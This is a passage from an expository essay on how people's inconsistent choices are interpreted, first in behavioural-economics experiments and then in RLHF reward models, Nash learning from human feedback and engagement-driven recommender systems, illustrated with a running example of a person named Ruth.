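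The results of the two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people do when they break a rule they have accepted. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who never accepted the rule, and it is hard to see how breaking it could be a mistake by those people's own standards.

But "intentional" may be too strong a word for some of the 167 cases. They would include a bored participant who didn't pick the rule, broke it by accident and changed nothing. Someone who ended up accepting the rule but still broke it belongs to neither group, and Herweg and colleagues put her among the 147 cases they couldn't interpret clearly. If she had thought about it and wanted both the rule and the choices that broke it, she would be the participant most like Ruth.

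### Accidental and deliberate inconsistency

People are also inconsistent without misleading descriptions or difficult rules. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 33 people while they made up to 108 choices each. Each time, participants picked their favorite point on a graphed line, where every point stood for a gamble with equal chances of two payments.

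None of the 33 participants was fully consistent. The median person's choices contained 59 contradictions, compared with more than 4,500 for a computer choosing at random. Some of the brain areas that track how much a person values what she chooses were also more active when a choice was more inconsistent. Kurtz-David and colleagues propose that the brain's calculation of value varies randomly from moment to moment, much as its response to the same sight or sound does.

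A correlation can't establish that explanation. One of the areas also responds to how difficult a choice is, so difficult choices could cause both the activity and the inconsistency. But if the explanation is right, a designer can average out some contradictions without sacrificing anything the person endorses. For example, if Ruth's breakfast orders vary only because her brain is noisy, the variation doesn't reflect a preference.

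But people also vary their choices on purpose. In "Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization" (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told participants in advance that they would be asked the same question several times in a row. A large majority still gave different answers to some questions. They are unlikely to have forgotten the answers they had just given, and some paid to have a coin toss decide.

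A standard reward function cannot represent a preference for mixing options. If it scores one option higher, the person should choose that option every time, and if the options are tied, she gains nothing by mixing them. Ruth may want each breakfast on some mornings, but a designer who treats her variation as noise would always pick the one she chooses more often. He could tell her in advance that he will ask about the next five mornings. If she still varies her choices, she probably wants the variety.

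Deliberate variety could also affect the other experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment can't detect a preference for randomising. Someone who chose one lottery the first time and another the second may have wanted some of each. If so, the conflict the experiment was meant to reveal would arise only because she was asked to be consistent.

### Lotteries without the risk

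Some researchers think many familiar patterns in risky choice are errors that people would disown if the problems were easier. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. As the research blog Data Colada explains, participants in five similar experiments said how much they valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but its description is just as complicated.

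People often value a small chance of a prize at more than its average payout and a large chance at less. In prospect theory, a widely used description of risky choice, this happens because people weight probabilities unevenly. Oprea found the same pattern for the mirrors, often just as strongly, and participants who showed it for mirrors tended to show it for lotteries too. No one has a reason to value a certain $2.50 at $4, so he took this as evidence that the difficulty of the calculation produces much of the pattern for both mirrors and lotteries.

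If that is right, some apparent tastes for risk are biases in the sense of errors, and removing them sacrifices nothing the person cares about. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu disputed Oprea's result in 2025. They excluded the 75% of participants who had made any error in the training questions, and the pattern for the mirrors seemed to disappear in the median valuations of the rest. A participant who mistook the mirrors for lotteries would value both the same way, so Oprea may have measured confusion about his instructions rather than difficulty in working out a value.

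Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern remains in the mean even for this smaller group, and that the median summarises these data badly. Both sides can be right about the statistic they use. Suppose six out of ten people value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the other four value it at $5. The median is $2.50, which suggests that nobody misvalues the mirror, while the mean is $3.50, which suggests that everybody overvalues it a little.

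Another critic accepts that riskless tasks can produce these irrational patterns and says researchers have known this for decades. But he argues that Oprea draws the wrong conclusion, because getting a riskless task wrong doesn't show that the same answer to a lottery is wrong. Someone might overvalue the mirror because she can't do the arithmetic and overvalue the lottery because she enjoys hoping for $25. Oprea says in *Reply to Data Colada* that he never proposed replacing prospect theory with complexity. He points out that the theory describes behaviour and that researchers have long been unsure what exactly it describes.

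The dispute matters less for Ruth, because her choice involves no difficult arithmetic. A simpler menu wouldn't make her want only one of the breakfasts.

### What a changed answer shows

A volunteer who changes her answer may have discovered a mistake, may be deferring to the experimenter, or may have formed a new preference in response to the question. The experiments provide some evidence for each explanation.

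Discovery is the most natural explanation when the rule is easy to understand and there seems to be no good reason to violate it. It fits the high correction rates in the top rows of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results. Deference would explain why some people changed their choices to obey a nonsense rule. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because in Osnabrück the argument for following Savage's rule persuaded a larger share of its readers than the argument for breaking it. People who were only doing what economists told them would have followed both arguments equally.

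The third possibility is the hardest to rule out. In Osnabrück, 31 people who had followed Savage's rule switched to Allais's pattern after reading the case for it. They may have realised that they had always cared about certainty, or the argument may have made certainty attractive to them for the first time. Their choices would look the same either way. Asking them again a month later would help, since a preference that comes only from the wording should fade. But a preference the argument created could also last.

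A revision also doesn't show that the person no longer wants what she gave up. Savage still felt drawn to Gamble 4. Ruth could look at a record of her breakfasts and decide to eat bacon less often without treating her liking for it as an outlaw in Frankfurt's sense.

### When the conflict matters more

Lotteries are convenient for these experiments because researchers can pay out the prizes and calculate exactly which choices are inconsistent. But they are a poor substitute for conflicts like Ruth's, or one between a promise and a friendship. Few people have settled opinions about a 38% chance of €9 before an experimenter offers it. Participants lose little by changing their answers and don't have to explain the change to anyone. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a health coach could make someone better off by imposing consistency across different menus, but we can't tell from their results.

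When a moral principle conflicts with people's judgment of a case, they sometimes revise the principle. In "A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision" (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel asked people how far they agreed with a principle about saving as many lives as possible. Participants then read about a case in which following the principle required something nearly all of them judged wrong. Many kept their judgment of the case and agreed less with the principle afterwards, and the change lasted several hours. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, by contrast, people who resolved a clash usually kept the rule and changed the particular choices. Someone with a strong view about a case may treat it as evidence against the rule, so a designer who assumes that the general principle is always a person's considered view would misunderstand them.

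But strong opinions aren't always stable. In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey on moral questions, then used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. So if Ruth gives a good reason for choosing porridge, the designer should check whether she would have defended bacon equally well if he had told her she chose it.

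## What reward models do with contradictory human judgments

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They ask people to choose between two answers to the same request. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This turns contradictory judgments into one reward function without anyone asking which of them the judges endorse.

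In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, which covers events up to 2026, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices. Developers rely on these where there is no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, while for mathematics they can check the answer. Some forms let a judge mark how much better one answer is, but training usually reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". Newer methods skip the separate reward model, but Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that these methods capture equivalent preferences from the same data. Training doesn't account for meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that some economists think meta-preferences make preferences very hard to measure, and that the RLHF process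 doesn't reflect this view.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. This assumes that a number can measure preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces that assumption to Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure everything in life on one scale.

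The model works well for a judge who is consistent but a little erratic. If she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model predicts that she will pick A over C about 84% of the time.

Suppose instead that she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. To match these preferences, the model would have to score A 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives each answer a score that predicts its overall share of wins. Each answer wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, or half the time overall, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. More judgments in the same proportions wouldn't change this. A judge who tossed a coin each time would produce the same scores, even though her choices would split evenly within each pair.

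With real data, the scores would rarely tie exactly. One answer could come out ahead because of a few extra wins by chance, or because of the language model the reward model was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical human judgments but started some from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love", and this difference was surprisingly durable.

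They didn't test cycles, but a leaning that survives training could well matter most where the human judgments cancel out. If Ruth's judgments left her sister, the painting class and the walk tied, the choice between Gemma and Llama might decide whether she spends Sunday with her sister or at the painting class.

A contradiction that few people would endorse can survive in a reward model. The 2025 study had ten openly available reward models score every possible one-word answer to a question. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. The pattern reversed when the question was negative, much as wording affects people's judgments.

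### Two moods and a Borda count

A judge's answers also depend on things the reward model never receives, such as her mood. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these hidden context. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons each option wins.

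Suppose Ruth judges breakfasts for a meal-planning assistant. She is in a disciplined mood for 60% of her judgments and hungry for the rest:

| Rank | Disciplined (60%) | Hungry (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Porridge | Bacon |
| Second | Bacon | Cold toast |
| Third | Cold toast | Porridge |

Ruth chooses porridge over each of the other two breakfasts, bacon and toast, 60% of the time. She chooses bacon over porridge 40% of the time but always chooses it over toast, so bacon wins 70% of its comparisons on average. The reward model therefore scores bacon highest, although Ruth usually chooses porridge over it. If she had never judged toast, porridge would have scored highest.

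*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work on learned voting rules, treats this as a known failure of RLHF. It explains that a Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. In Ruth's case, the result depends on a breakfast she doesn't want. One could defend it on the grounds that bacon is never her last choice, but nobody asks whether she would accept that defence.

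A reward model can do even worse on a lopsided cycle than on an even one. Suppose Ruth picks her sister over the class 90% of the time, the class over the walk 70% of the time, and the walk over her sister 60% of the time. Her sister wins 65% of her comparisons on average, the walk 45% and the class 40%. The learned order is sister, walk, class, which reverses two of the three preferences, although reversing only the weakest would have broken the cycle. HodgeRank would produce the same order from these percentages, so this is a familiar drawback of adding up margins.

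Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with averaging each option's value across the hidden contexts. The two methods agree when the context only adds random noise of the same kind to every option, so ordinary inattention does little harm. But in general no method can recover the average from choices alone. Suppose the only options are bacon and porridge, and disciplined Ruth values porridge at 6 and bacon at 5. Hungry Ruth values porridge at 0, and she might value bacon at 10 or only at 1. Ruth makes the same choices in both cases, but bacon averages 7 in the first and 3.4 in the second, while porridge averages 3.6 in both, so her choices can't show which option has the higher average.

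### One person or several

A reward model would learn exactly the same scores if Ruth's two moods were two groups of people, 60% of them disciplined and 40% hungry. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help with college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. That is unfair to the poorer students. When the reward model favors Ruth's disciplined preferences over her hungry ones, nobody else is harmed, and the question is which of her own preferences should count.

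If choices are pooled and anonymous, a designer can't tell whether contradictory judgments come from one person contradicting herself or from people disagreeing with each other. He can find out by recording who made each choice and showing the same person the same pair of responses several times. But he still can't tell whether someone who contradicts herself endorses both answers, had a change of mood or pressed the wrong button.

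With enough data, however, the designer could conclude from the 70% cycle that at least some judgments followed no fixed ranking. A consistent ranking, whether it comes from one of Ruth's moods or one member of a crowd, can agree with at most two of the three preferences. If every judgment came from such a ranking, and the mix of moods or people was the same for each pair, the three percentages could add up to at most 200%. Three times 70% is 210%. Perhaps the judge thinks about company when she compares one pair and exercise when she compares another. A cycle at 65% wouldn't support the same conclusion, because it adds up to only 195%. The reward model gives equal scores in both cases, so the designer would have to look at the original choices.

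Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores. They tested it on a public set of judgments, half of which rated answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When one version of the model learned only from the helpfulness judgments, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness judgments alone but fell to 53% for the combined set, which suggests that the judgments conflict.

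They then scored each answer near the bottom of its spread. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25.1% of the time. With the cautious scores from another version, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is useful for safety, but cautious scoring also resolves the conflict, by favouring whichever option is never rated very low. In Ruth's case, that would probably be bacon.

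### Longer sessions, less value

People who compare two answers for a reward model at least know that someone is asking for their opinion, whereas social media platforms learn mostly from what people click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves the chips or hopes someone will take them away.

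Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Ruth watches short cooking videos in the evening. On reflection, each video is worth 2 to her while she is still interested, and the time it takes is worth 1. After each video there is an 80% chance that she is still interested, so her interest lasts for five videos on average. But each video also has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, which then starts the next one before she can decide to stop. Once her interest has gone, every further video costs her 1. On average,

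session length = 1/(1 − 0.8) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (2 − 1)/(1 − 0.8) − p/(1 − p)

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching | Average session | Value to her on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 videos | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 videos | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 videos | 0 |
| More than 5/6 | She stays away | 0 |

If a platform makes its videos steadily harder to stop watching, a user's sessions will get longer and longer until she suddenly leaves. The longest sessions are worth nothing to her. A session of nine videos could be worth 1 to her if the videos are just hard to stop watching, or 9 if they hold her interest for longer. The platform can't tell which from session length, which fits Mindermann and Armstrong's broader finding about behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow for videos that are both harder to stop watching and more valuable, so appealing to impulse isn't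 always harmful.

They acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones, which is a normative assumption. It suits someone who wishes she had gone to bed. But Ruth also values spontaneity, and she may be glad of an evening she didn't plan. In the third row of the table, she watches an average of four videos after losing interest. If each gives her an idle pleasure that she endorses and values at 1, the longer session leaves her no worse off, because the pleasure makes up for the time.

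### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they collected tweets for 806 users. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied.

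| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users barely preferred its choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the most recent political tweets. This is decent evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want, at least in politics. However, it comes from one platform in one month, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall.

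Milli and colleagues also rearranged each user's tweets by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The researchers suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking users what they want will preserve some of what a critic would call bias, because the users endorse it. The comparison was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have given users more tweets from civil opponents to choose from.

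### When the irrationality is one she endorses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI system that learns from behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then promote them. They add that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, because a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something worthwhile to achieve its goal, while one that knows only their irrationalities can do so without giving them anything.

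They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five features that concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that concern her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let D be the distance between the video and the user on the first set of features, and E the distance on the second. She watches to the end with probability e^(−D² − E²), and the video is worth 10 − 100D² to her, where 0 is the value of doing something else.

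| How the service chooses | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The video she is most likely to finish, knowing both sets of features | 77% | about −2.4 |
| The video she would value most | 46% | about +3 |

The two sets of features affect what she watches in the same way. They differ only because Gorman and Armstrong count the first towards her reward and not the second. This is reasonable for tricks that nobody wants, but some people love cliffhangers. If a user endorsed all five "irrationalities" and all ten features counted equally, the video she was most likely to finish would also be the one she valued most. The service in the top row would then serve her as well as it could, and the one in the bottom row would leave out half of what she cared about.

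Gorman and Armstrong use "irrationality" to mean bias in the relative sense. If a resolution drops Ruth's liking for bacon and she keeps ordering it, then by that definition her orders are irrational and a café that serves her bacon is exploiting a weakness, though she would not describe it that way.

Their warning still applies to Ruth in another way. A system that learned only that she likes bacon could serve it every morning, at the expense of her wish to be slim. Her liking for bacon isn't a mistake, but the system can still use it to influence her. Designers therefore have reason to limit how much any single preference can drive the system, but they should still give endorsed preferences some value. Gorman and Armstrong would have designers supply the missing normative assumptions, including meta-preferences about how to settle conflicts, such as that moral values matter more than tastes.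 That rule would help when Ruth's promise to her sister clashes with her appetite, but not when she chooses between bacon and porridge.

### Keeping the cycle

A reward model that gives each answer its own score cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the standard models treat people's feedback as transitive whether or not it is, and describes an alternative from game theory. In the version presented in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), a model compares two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. It can therefore represent the cycle, for example by giving each of the three preferences a probability of 70%.

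Training then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that no other beats more than half the time. Always answering A is not an equilibrium, because a rival that always answers C beats it 70% of the time. If the chatbot instead gives each answer a third of the time, a rival that always answers A wins 50% of the time against A, 70% against B and 30% against C, which averages 50%. Rivals that always answer B or C also average 50%, so the equal mixture is the equilibrium. With a reward model, all three answers score the same, so a chatbot that always answered A would do as well as any other.

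Munos and colleagues present a similar cycle, produced by three types of people, in which each answer beats the next two times in three. If one type becomes slightly rarer, a chatbot that maximises a reward model switches to always giving the same answer, and a tiny change in the proportions determines which answer that is. The Nash mixture changes only slightly.

But the mixture doesn't always match the strength of the preferences. In Ruth's lopsided cycle, the equilibrium recommends the walk on four Sundays in seven, her sister on two and the class on one. Her strongest preference is for her sister over the class, but the mixture rarely recommends the class, and she prefers the walk to her sister. Ruth might be surprised that her strongest preference leads to so much walking.

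Nash learning also sacrifices preferences when there is no cycle. In the example with two moods, porridge beats each of the other breakfasts 60% of the time, so the equilibrium is porridge every day. Bradley-Terry training would choose bacon. Neither method gives her the mixture she might want, porridge on most mornings and bacon on some.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a more stable way to find the equilibrium and applies it to large language models. Going by Lambert's account of current practice, such methods are still the exception. They also preserve any cycle in the judgments, including one the judge would reject if she saw it. A mixture suits Sundays because the choice recurs every week, but if the cycle were among three careers, the same method would amount to choosing one at random.
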